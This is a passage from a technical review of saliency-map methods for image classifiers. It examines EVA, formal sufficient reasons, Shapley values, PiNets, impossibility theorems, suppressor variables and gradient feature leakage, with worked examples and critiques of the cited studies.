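Adjoint inversion was best at pointing on both datasets but had the lowest overlap on the bird images. Shu attributes the low overlap to the method picking out edges and small parts of the object, while the CAM methods cover it broadly. This is plausible, and low overlap would not be a fault if the network used only those parts.

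The large margins in the deletion results are hard to interpret because the methods work at different resolutions. ConvNeXt's last grid has 7 by 7 cells, so the CAM methods can only rank blocks of 32 by 32 pixels (with some smoothing), while adjoint inversion can rank single pixels. Removing scattered pixels along a bird's edges damages its shape and texture everywhere at once, so a map that simply traced those edges might also do well. Comparisons with integrated gradients, or with a class map from the raw VJP, would show how much of the advantage comes from resolution and how much from the correctors. Shu's controls for the channel pictures randomise the correctors but keep the network, so they do not replace the randomised-weights check either.

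### Removing the channels themselves

In one experiment, Shu changed the network instead of the image. Shu marked the tail of one Birman cat and ranked the channels in ConvNeXt's last stage by what share of the squared brightness in each channel's picture fell on the tail. Shu then set channels to zero in this order for every Birman photograph in the test set and recorded the average probability of "Birman".

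| Channels removed | Most tail first | Random order | Least tail first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The random column is an average over 50 random orders. Removing the channels whose pictures showed the most tail hurt the prediction most, although the ranking came from a single photograph. The pictures therefore contain some information about which channels matter, and this result is better evidence than a sharp heat map.

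The experiment still gives evidence only about channels. It changed no pixels, so it doesn't show that the network used the tail. A channel with a bright tail in its picture may also respond to the face, fur or eyes. The ranking could also favour channels with larger activations or class weights, and removing those would hurt the prediction wherever their pictures were bright. Repeating the ranking with a patch of background, or comparing only channels of similar strength, would help show whether it does. Replacing the tail in the photographs would directly test whether the network used it.

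The network is also highly redundant, which makes single channels hard to judge. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, Shu kept 10% of ConvNeXt's last-stage channels and trained a new linear classifier on them. Accuracy fell only from 88.23% to 87.50%. A channel may look dispensable only because others carry the same information, as with the two pixels that could each switch on the output.

### A transformer

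The method carries over poorly to a vision transformer. Shu placed correctors between the blocks of a ViT-B/16 and reconstructed 185 photographs of pets. After removing the average colour, the correlation between the reconstruction and the photograph was 0.217, compared with 0.009 for untrained correctors and $-0.038$ for the raw signal. This is a clear improvement, but it accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the photograph. The reconstructions had only about 8% of the photographs' contrast, and their outlines became easy to see only after Shu increased the contrast for display.

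In the transformer, unlike in the convolutional networks, the full signed sum did not put more of its brightness on the animal than the positive and negative parts did. Only the convolutional results therefore support the explanation that backgrounds cancel. Containment would mean even less for the transformer, because attention connects all the patches from the first block, so the effective receptive field of almost any later unit can include the whole image.

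## Guarantees that test every allowed change to the image

Shu's containment theorem relies on gradients at one image, so it covers only tiny changes to that image. Larger changes are harder to cover because there are so many. Testing every combination of hidden segments in an image with 64 segments would take more than $10^{19}$ runs of the network. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, avoid these runs by calculating limits on the network's output that hold for a whole set of altered images. Their method, EVA (Explaining using Verified Perturbation Analysis), turns these limits into a heat map.

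### Limits on the output

The user first chooses which changes to allow. In the EVA experiments, each pixel's value may change by at most $\varepsilon$. A program called a verifier then computes lower and upper limits on each class score that hold for every allowed image.

The simplest verifiers pass intervals through the network. If $x_1$ lies between 2 and 4 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2, then $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0 and 4. A ReLU turns the interval from $-1$ to 3 into the interval from 0 to 3. Repeating this for every layer takes little more work than running the network.

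The limits are always valid but usually too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that two neurons can depend on the same pixel. For example, it gives $x_1 - x_1$, which is always 0, a range from $-2$ to 2. Better verifiers bound the output between two linear functions of the pixels, which lets some of the shared terms cancel. Exact verifiers exist for ReLU networks, but they quickly become too slow as the networks grow.

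### How EVA scores a region

Let $c$ be the predicted class and $B$ the set of allowed changes. From the verifier's upper limits $\overline{f}$ and lower limits $\underline{f}$, EVA computes how far another class could get ahead:

$$\overline{AO}(B) = \max_{c' \neq c} \overline{f}_{c'}(B) - \underline{f}_c(B)$$

If this number is zero or less, no allowed change can put another class ahead. To score a region $u$, EVA repeats the calculation with the pixels in $u$ held at their original values and all others free to move:

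$$\text{EVA}(u) = \overline{AO}(B) - \overline{AO}(B_u)$$

A region therefore scores highly if holding it fixed makes the prediction much harder to change. Occlusion instead removes one region and keeps the rest.

The two methods can disagree completely. Suppose the dog score depends on two pixels that are both 1, the cat score is always 0.5, and each pixel may change by up to 1.

| Dog score | Occlusion | EVA |
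|---|---|---|
| Either pixel is enough: $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Both pixels are needed: $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

EVA handles redundant pixels well, because holding either one fixed keeps the dog score at 1. When the network needs both pixels, holding only one fixed doesn't help, because changing the other is enough to remove the dog score. EVA then gives both pixels a score of zero, even though both matter. With a smaller limit of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each would score 0.5.

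Fel and colleagues prove that EVA gives a positive score to every pixel involved in the smallest change that alters the prediction, and zero to all others. The proof assumes that there is only one such change, that $\varepsilon$ is exactly its size, and that the verifier's limits are exact. Their experiments used a fixed $\varepsilon$ and inexact limits.

### When loose limits create a highlight

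Inexact limits can make EVA highlight a pixel that has no effect on any image. Take the scores

$$f_{\text{dog}} = x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_3) - \text{ReLU}(x_3), \qquad f_{\text{cat}} = x_2$$

at the image $(3, 1, 1)$, with each pixel free to change by up to 1. Pixel 3 always cancels, but interval arithmetic treats its two terms as if they could vary separately and lets them lower the dog score by 2.

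| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA with exact limits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EVA with interval limits | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Holding pixel 3 fixed removes the uncertainty it adds to the verifier's upper limit, and EVA counts that improvement toward the pixel's importance. The brightest pixel in the map is therefore a hallucinated region in the strongest sense. Each limit is still correct for every allowed image, but the difference between two upper limits is not a limit on the true difference. A verifier that uses linear functions would get this example right because the ReLU is linear over the whole range of pixel 3, but it could still fail if the range crossed zero.

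The choice of verifier also affected the maps for handwritten digits. Fel and colleagues found that $\overline{AO}(B)$ averaged 4.58 with intervals alone and 1.55 with a combination of three techniques. The deletion score, where lower is better, improved from 0.148 to 0.089 on the same network and images. Even the best average is above zero, so the verifier could not rule out a different prediction for the average digit.

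The digit network had five dense layers with about 245,000 parameters and took 28 by 28 pixel images. A second network, with three convolutional and two dense layers, classified the 32 by 32 pixel photographs of CIFAR-10 with 75% accuracy. EVA scored the cells of a 12 by 12 grid rather than single pixels, so each map needed 145 calculations of the limits. A batch of at least 100 maps took 1.29 seconds for the digits and 12.7 seconds for the photographs.

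On the digits, EVA clearly beat the eight other methods in the deletion and insertion tests, but verification may not be the reason. When Fel and colleagues estimated the same quantity from random samples, the deletion score was 0.101, close to EVA's 0.089. On CIFAR-10, the sampled scores correlated better than EVA's with the drop in the network's output (0.397 against 0.352), although sampling took more than ten times as long.

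EVA's theoretical guarantee does not extend to the ImageNet results, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. For VGG-16, they estimated the range of activations in the second-to-last layer by sampling and verified only the part of the network after it. Samples can miss the extremes, so the estimated range may be too narrow. This version also took about a minute per image.

### Sets of pixels that settle the prediction

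The verifier's limits can support a stronger claim than EVA's scores do. If $\overline{AO}(B_u)$ is zero or less, no allowed change to the other pixels can alter the prediction while the region $u$ is held fixed. Such a region is a formal sufficient reason, also known as an abductive explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls a sufficient reason *minimal* if dropping any one pixel breaks the guarantee, and *minimum* if no other sufficient reason has fewer pixels.

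Suppose a network predicts "dog" whenever

$$2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1.5 > 0$$

and each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. For an image with all three pixels at 1, the left side is 2.5.

- **Holding pixel 1** leaves at least $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, so pixel 1 is sufficient on its own.
- **Holding pixels 2 and 3** also leaves at least 0.5, so they are sufficient together.
- **Holding only pixel 2, or only pixel 3,** can leave as little as $-0.5$, so neither is sufficient alone.

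Both $\{1\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$ are minimal, but only $\{1\}$ is minimum. The usual algorithm starts with every pixel held and tries to free them one at a time. If it starts with pixel 1, it ends with $\{2, 3\}$. If it starts with pixel 3 and then tries pixel 2, it ends with $\{1\}$. The explanation therefore depends partly on the order in which the algorithm tries the pixels, and choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter.

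The algorithm also can't test each pixel separately and then free all those that pass. Any one of the three pixels can vary safely while the other two stay fixed, but freeing all three lets the left side fall to $-1.5$. *FAME* (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations) adds up the most that each freed pixel could lower the left side, and the total must stay within the margin of 2.5. Here pixel 1 can lower it by 2 and the other two by 1 each. The method frees as many pixels as fit, here pixels 2 and 3, and keeps pixel 1. For a deep network, a verifier supplies linear limits in place of the exact formula. Loose limits overstate the possible drop, so the method may keep pixels that it could safely free.

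An exact minimal sufficient reason cannot include a disconnected pixel, because freeing that pixel would not affect the guarantee. EVA's scores lack this protection against hallucination, and Boumazouza and colleagues, including EVA co-author Ducoffe, criticise methods like EVA for often losing the mathematical properties of a formal explanation. With an inexact verifier, however, a disconnected pixel can remain, as it did in the EVA example.

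A pixel outside the set may still influence the output. In the example, pixel 2 raises the dog score even if the reason given is $\{1\}$. A viewer who reads the set as a complete list of the evidence would miss pixel 2's influence.

### The largest networks

Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of their kind for a ResNet, using the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10. They say exact methods are intractable at that scale.

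Verifiers have also been applied to much bigger networks, at least for a single question about each image. In an annual competition, research teams try to prove properties of given networks or find counterexamples. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the next edition ranked 13 tools, with $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN first. The benchmarks included vision transformers and VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters.

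VGG-16 is therefore a reasonable guide to the largest image classifiers that verifiers attempted in 2026. A tool scores zero on a problem when it runs out of time, so VGG-16's inclusion in the benchmarks doesn't show how many of its problems the tools solved. A proof is also much easier when only a few pixels can change than when every pixel can. Boumazouza and colleagues note that on ImageNet, even networks trained for robustness may have provably safe regions that span only a few pixels.

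An explanation also takes many more queries than a robustness check. The 2026 rules allow six hours per benchmark, which could mean 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each. Freeing the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one at a time takes 50,176 queries. If each took the full 3.6 minutes, a single explanation would take 125 days.

Even a successful proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verifiers model exact real arithmetic while computers round. Ladner and colleagues found no complete solution for cases very close to the boundary between two predictions. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, so the organisers don't take the tools' correctness for granted.

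### The dummy axiom and Shapley values

Guaranteeing that disconnected pixels get a score of zero takes much less computation. The sensitivity axiom includes this requirement, which is also called the *dummy axiom*. Integrated gradients satisfies it because the gradient for such a pixel is zero everywhere along the line from the baseline to the image. The method still satisfies it when software approximates the integral with a few dozen steps.

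Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players. For images, let $v(S)$ be the network's output when the pixels in the set $S$ keep their values and all others take baseline values. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1, \dots, N\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in the output when pixel $i$ appears, taken over every order in which the $N$ pixels could appear. In the example where either of two pixels is enough, whichever appears first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half. For a disconnected pixel, every difference in brackets is zero.

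The guarantee depends on how the method fills in the missing pixels. Some versions use values that are likely in the training data, given the visible pixels. Suppose the output is $x_1$, both pixels have an average of 0, and they are equal in every training image. At the image $(1, 1)$, knowing that pixel 2 is 1 implies that pixel 1 is also 1, so $v(\{2\}) = 1$. Both pixels then score one half, although the network ignores pixel 2. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite two earlier papers that found the same problem with this version of SHAP, a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

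Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for photographs, because $N$ pixels have $2^N$ subsets. In their image experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues used a version of SHAP that blocks out groups of pixels. If a group contains one pixel that the network uses and one that it ignores, blocking out the whole group can't show which one mattered.

### Building the explanation into the model

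Another approach makes the explanation part of the computation. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that a map should come before the prediction and feed directly into it through a simple operation. Their networks, called PiNets, compute a map of coefficients $\pi(x)$ and then add up

$$y = a + \sum_i \pi_i(x)\, x_i$$

The contributions $\pi_i(x)\,x_i$ and the constant $a$ sum to the output exactly, and no separate method has to estimate them afterwards.

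This does not prevent hallucinated regions, because each coefficient can depend on the entire image. Take two pixels with $\pi_1(x) = x_2$ and $\pi_2(x) = 1 - x_1$. The output is

$$y = x_2 x_1 + (1 - x_1)x_2 = x_2$$

At the image $(1, 1)$, the contributions are $(1, 0)$. The map gives all the credit to pixel 1, which accurately describes the last step of the computation, but pixel 2 alone determines the output. Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise a related problem, in which a map highlights a cat but the network used a litter box to produce the map. They propose feeding the highlighted image back into the network during training and penalising any change in the map.

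They tested PiNets on detecting a triangle in artificial images with up to four shapes. One version classified the images accurately but produced random-looking maps. A better design located the triangles, and the feedback step raised its performance to roughly that of Grad-CAM when both used the best brightness cut-off. Training with 25 correct maps made the highlighted shapes nearly perfect after this cut-off. These tests measure localisation, so they don't show whether the network used every pixel that the map highlighted.

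### Why a guaranteed score can still mislead

Integrated gradients and the usual Shapley values also satisfy completeness, so their scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average over several baselines). They satisfy *linearity* too, which here means that if a model is a sum of single-pixel functions, each pixel's score depends only on its own function. In a 2024 PNAS paper, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any method with both properties can be useless for inferring how the model behaves near the image.

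Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or stays flat when one pixel changes by up to $\delta$. The user applies some rule to the attribution scores. Let the sensitivity be the rule's chance of detecting the rise, and the specificity its chance of correctly accepting a flat model, each in the worst case over all models of that kind. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

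A coin flip already achieves equality. The result holds for any two local behaviours if the baseline lies partly outside the range being examined and the class of models is flexible enough, as it is for ordinary ReLU networks.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the image but have the same score. Each model depends on only one pixel and can behave in any way near that pixel's actual value. By linearity and completeness, the pixel's score equals the model's output at that value minus its average output at the baseline. Changing the function farther from that value changes the average, and therefore the score, without affecting the behaviour near the image, so any local behaviour can have any score.

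The table shows four such models for a pixel of brightness 0.5 and a black baseline. The outputs follow straight lines between the listed points.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Score | Near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | flat |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | falls |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | flat |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | rises |

A pixel can score 1 when the output is flat or falling, and 0 when it is flat or rising. The dummy axiom still holds for model C, which never depends on the pixel and gives it a score of zero. But a zero score does not prove that a pixel is irrelevant, since the pixel in model D also scores zero and affects the output. A nonzero score from integrated gradients does prove that the output depends on the pixel somewhere between the baseline and the image.

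The theorem is a weaker objection if the user wants to compare the image with the baseline. Model A's score of 1 correctly describes what happens when the pixel turns black. Problems arise when someone uses the score to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the overall result.

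To test whether the worst-case theorem matters for trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and examined how the outputs responded when single features changed by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these responses about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The problem with images is therefore not limited to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity.

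### Testing the model directly

The theorem limits what a user can infer from scores, but the user can also simply change the pixels and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries $n$ random changes and reports dependence if any of them moves the output by more than $\varepsilon$. (This $\varepsilon$ is a change in the output, unlike the one in EVA.) If a model's output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in its input, the test for one pixel has perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

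$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a 5% change in the pixel and a 1% change in the output, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten pixels that can vary together, such as a watermark on an X-ray, the test needs about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and at the same rate 20 pixels would need roughly 200 million. Treating the watermark as a single object takes only two runs, but this tests only the difference between the watermark being present and absent.

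A random test can prove that the output depends on a region by finding one altered image that changes the output, but failing to find one, however many images it tries, doesn't prove independence. A verifier can prove independence, although loose limits may prevent it from doing so even when the region has no effect.

| Guarantee | What it rules out | Which images it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
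| Dummy axiom, integrated gradients | Credit for a disconnected pixel | All | Typically 20 to 100 gradients |
| Dummy axiom, exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline | Credit for a disconnected pixel | All | Up to $2^N$ runs |
| $\overline{AO}(B)$ of zero or less | Another class getting ahead | All allowed changes to one image | One calculation of the limits |
| Exact minimal sufficient reason | A pixel that could be freed without losing the guarantee | All allowed changes to one image | About one verifier query per pixel |
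| PiNet | A gap between the contributions and the output | All | One run, but of a specially trained network |
| Direct test | A false report of dependence | All allowed changes to one image | About 20,000 runs for ten pixels |

By comparison, Shu's theorem for the raw signal needs only one backward pass, but it covers only infinitesimal changes to one image.

With a small $\varepsilon$, the verifier gives tight limits, but they are not very informative about missing objects because they cover little more than faint noise, which can't remove a dog from a photograph. An $\varepsilon$ large enough to erase the dog also allows vast numbers of images that no camera would produce. The limits then become loose, and a single unrealistic image can stop the verifier from certifying a region, even if the region is inert under every realistic replacement.

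## Pixels the model uses although they say nothing about the label

If changing a pixel changes the output, the model uses that pixel. Some researchers would still call it an error for a saliency map to highlight the pixel if it has no statistical relation to the label. An accurate model may need such pixels, so the dispute is about what a saliency map is for.

### A pixel that cancels a disturbance

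Suppose a label $z$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and a disturbance $d$, which has nothing to do with the label, affects two pixels:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label perfectly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use this example to introduce *suppressor variables*, inputs that have no statistical association with the label but improve predictions because the model can use them to remove noise from another input.

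For $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, the image is $(4, 3)$ and the output is 1. Gradient times input gives $(4, -3)$, as do integrated gradients and occlusion with a black baseline. All three maps highlight pixel 2, although pixel 2 alone predicts the label no better than chance.

The model would do much worse without pixel 2. If $d$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the sign of pixel 1 alone gives the right label only about 63% of the time. Pixel 2 is informative once pixel 1 is known. If pixel 1 is 4, for example, the label is 1 when pixel 2 is 3 and $-1$ when pixel 2 is 5.

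In a photograph, the suppressor might be a patch of background that shows the general lighting, which a model can use to correct the brightness of the object (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023, *XAI-TRIS*). Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, imagine a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to measure the noise. A saliency map for this model may highlight both regions.

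### Two verdicts on the same highlight

Wilming, Haufe and their colleagues count the highlight on pixel 2 as a false positive. They propose that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the label, because people tend to assume such an association when told that a feature is important. They give the example of a pathologist who looks for familiar patterns in a saliency map of a tissue image and ignores the rest, which could reinforce a false belief.

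The mistake could also lead to useless interventions. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would alter the model's decision. For the image $(4, 3)$, the nearest point on the boundary between the two labels is $(3.5, 3.5)$, so the explanation includes raising pixel 2 by 0.5. This changes the output but not the condition that the label stands for. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the same point about treating a symptom, which may change the model's output without affecting the underlying condition.

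The opposite view is that the map describes the model correctly. The sensitivity axiom behind integrated gradients requires that if an image and a baseline differ in one pixel and produce different outputs, that pixel gets a nonzero score. The images $(4, 3)$ and $(4, 0)$ differ only in pixel 2, and their outputs are 1 and 4, so a method that always gives a suppressor a score of zero breaks the axiom. A benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Wilming and colleagues, is closer to this view because its main purpose is to help people understand a model's internal mechanics.

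The two sides are answering different questions. The gradient for pixel 2 is $-1$ in the model $x_1 - x_2$ and 0 in a worse model that uses only $x_1$. This correctly shows that only the first model would fail if the sensor behind pixel 2 broke. Wilming and colleagues' definition classifies pixel 2 the same way for both models, because it concerns only the inputs and the label. That classification is useful to someone who wants to learn which measurements are signs of a disease.

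Pixel 2 has no association with the label, but it affects the output. Highlighting it is therefore not a hallucination under the definition of a hallucinated region used so far.

### Methods that give the suppressor a score of zero

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that common methods give in a more general version of the example, with Gaussian noise in both inputs. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best linear model weights the inputs in the ratio $1 : -c s_1/s_2$. The suppressor can therefore have the larger weight. For example, if pixel 2 recorded $0.4d$, the best model would be $x_1 - 2.5x_2$. Keeping only the highest-scoring pixels would then not remove the suppressor.

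When the noise is correlated, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all assign importance to the suppressor. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Pixel flipping, the idea behind deletion tests, also assigns importance to the suppressor, so a deletion test cannot determine whether the suppressor should be assigned any.

The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero all use statistics of the training data. The simplest is Pattern, which scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the two-pixel example, the output is always $z$, which has covariance 1 with pixel 1 and 0 with pixel 2, so the map is $(1, 0)$.

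However, Pattern can highlight pixels that the model ignores. If we add a third pixel that is an exact copy of the label, $x_3 = z$, and keep the model $x_1 - x_2$, the covariance of pixel 3 with the output is 1, so the map becomes $(1, 0, 1)$. This map leaves out pixel 2, which the model needs, and highlights pixel 3. Pixel 3 is disconnected, so highlighting it is a hallucination in the strongest sense. Shapley values based on likely replacements have the same problem with correlated pixels.

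### Benchmarks that penalise suppressors

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested attribution methods on artificial data with 64 inputs and a linear relation between inputs and label. Many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

XAI-TRIS extended the test to non-linear problems. Clark and colleagues generated sets of 40,000 images, each 64 by 64 pixels, in which shapes made of four blocks (tetrominoes) lie on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

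- **Linear:** a T near the top left indicates one class, and an L near the bottom right indicates the other.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes and positions are the same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it.
- **Exclusive-or:** both shapes appear, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both brighter or both darker) or opposite signs.
- **Translation and rotation:** a T or an L appears anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.

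The background is independent noise, blurred noise or a photograph. Blurring creates suppressors because neighbouring pixels then share much of their noise. A pixel on the T contains signal plus noise, and a pixel just outside it contains similar noise without the signal, so a network can subtract the second from the first, as in the model $x_1 - x_2$.

Clark and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to three kinds of network and compared the maps with simple baselines such as random numbers and edge detectors. Popular methods often did not significantly outperform these baselines. The maps also varied greatly between kinds of network, even on the same task.

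These results are evidence that the maps are poor at finding which pixels carry information about the label, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the networks. The benchmark counts only the pixels of the tetrominoes as correct (and, in the linear and multiplicative tasks, those where the missing shape would have been). If a network subtracts the background next to a T, a map that shows this gets a worse score. Clark and colleagues did choose measures that put less weight on omissions, to allow for networks that use only part of a shape.

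### Removing suppressors from non-linear explanations

Pattern gives one map for a whole dataset, which isn't enough if different pixels matter in different images. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore developed a local version called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model $\tilde y = w \cdot x$ to the network's behaviour near the image, for example with LIME. It then weights the training images by how close they are to the image and scores each input $i$ by

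$$a_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_i, \tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that stabilises the estimate. Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear model's output here instead of the true label, because the label would explain the task and not the network.

They illustrate the method with two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a disturbance $d$:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

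The label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, and the best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. The gradient of this product is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. For $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$ it is $(1, 2, 1)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets the same score as $x_1$. According to Gjølbye and colleagues' derivation, PatternLocal's scores are proportional to $(1, 2, 0)$.

The derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but the method weights images by distance, which changes the covariances. The cancellation is exact only when the neighbourhood is very wide. Suppose $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are all normal with variance 1. The scores are proportional to $(1, 1.57, 0.29)$ with Gaussian distance weights of standard deviation 1, and to $(1, 1.68, 0.54)$ with a standard deviation of 0.5. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach the original $(1, 2, 1)$. A more local explanation therefore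 removes less of the suppressor. In Gjølbye and colleagues' simulation, the suppressor's average score was almost zero, so the method can work if the neighbourhood is wide enough.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the exclusive-or task and the task with moved and rotated shapes. But when the second task used a blurred background, PatternLocal did no better than edge detectors and sometimes did worse. Edge detectors find the shapes easily there because nothing else in the image has sharp edges.

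Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned each method's settings to match the correct answers on a validation set. PatternLocal had several settings to tune, while the plain gradient had none. A user with real images would not have correct answers to tune against.

The second test used brain scans of healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions added to each image. A convolutional network classified the lesions as regular or irregular in shape. PatternLocal and LIME scored segments of neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels. In the table, "distance" is how far the map's scores would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. "Outside" is the share of the total score that falls outside the lesions. Lower values are better for both.

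| Method | Distance, full map | Outside, full map | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Sobel edge detector | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

On the full maps, PatternLocal did worse than integrated gradients, the plain gradient and even the edge detector. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the comparison above 0.9 more realistic, because people often look only at the most important segments. In that comparison PatternLocal had the lowest distance, but 83% of its score still fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose share varied widely between images. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing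 methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong. However, PatternLocal improved on LIME in every column, which suggests that the correction helps when the starting point is the same.

### A digit and an empty block

A suppressor helps the model, but gradients can also highlight a region that the model hardly needs. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces a dataset called BlockMNIST to study this. Each image has a top and a bottom block. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same square pattern in every image. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

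Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, but their gradients highlighted both the digit and the square pattern. Adversarially robust networks, which learn from images altered slightly to cause errors, were equally accurate, and their gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues take the high accuracy to mean that the networks used only the digit. This doesn't follow, because in the suppressor example $x_1 - x_2$ is always right and still uses an uninformative pixel. Their better evidence is that the prediction stayed the same for almost every image when they set the whole pattern block to zero.

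Even so, the pattern block can still affect the class score that the gradient explains, because that score can change without changing the predicted class. Occlusion, which measures changes in the score, also highlighted the block in standard networks, as did integrated gradients and three other methods.

### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues call their explanation *feature leakage*, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they trained standard networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradients then highlighted only the digit block.

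A simplified version of the dataset shows how this happens. Each image has ten positions, and one of the first five contains the label, 1 or $-1$. All other positions are zero. The sum $x_1 + \dots + x_5$ classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions, although four of them are zero in any given image. The last five positions never contain the label, and their gradient is zero.

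The sum is a linear model, so its gradient is the same for every image. A non-linear network could in principle highlight only the position that contains the label, but Shah and colleagues prove that it need not. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units in the limit of infinitely many units. With $D$ positions, a label in one of the first $D/2$ and noise of size less than $1/(10D)$ at every position, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient has the same magnitude at all of the first $D/2$ positions and is zero at the rest. (The gradient here is that of the training loss, and each position can hold several pixels.)

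An earlier result connects the theorem to training by showing that if gradient descent on such networks converges, it converges to a classifier with the largest margin. The theorem proves only that one such classifier has these gradients, so another with the same margin could have different ones. In an experiment with 10,000 hidden units and no noise, a standard network did weight the five positions equally.

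Robust training removes the leakage by changing the classifier. Suppose an attacker can change every position by up to 0.35. If the label is 1, the attacker can lower the sum from 1 to $1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$, which reverses the prediction. A robust classifier could instead ignore any value between $-0.35$ and $0.35$, for example by computing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\text{ReLU}(x_i - 0.35) - \text{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.35)\big]$$

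Under the same attack, the position with the label still contributes $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.3$, and the other positions contribute nothing. The gradient on the original image is now 1 at the label's position and 0 at the empty positions. Shah and colleagues trained a network against attacks of this size, and its gradients likewise highlighted only the label's position.

The gradient is therefore correct for both classifiers. The standard one does respond to small changes at the empty positions, which is why the attack works. Shah and colleagues concede that gradients in BlockMNIST reflect what would happen if the pattern block changed. They object that a viewer would take the highlight to mean that the pattern was highly relevant to the prediction. This is a fair objection to showing gradients as evidence, but it isn't a fault in the gradient. Robust training also made networks less accurate than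 standard ones on unaltered real photographs.

### Does the gradient rank real pixels correctly?

On ordinary datasets, nobody knows in advance which pixels contain the useful information. Shah and colleagues therefore made two altered copies of each dataset, one that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients and one that kept only those with the smallest. They trained a new network on each copy. If the gradient ranks pixels well, the network trained on the pixels with the largest gradients should be more accurate.

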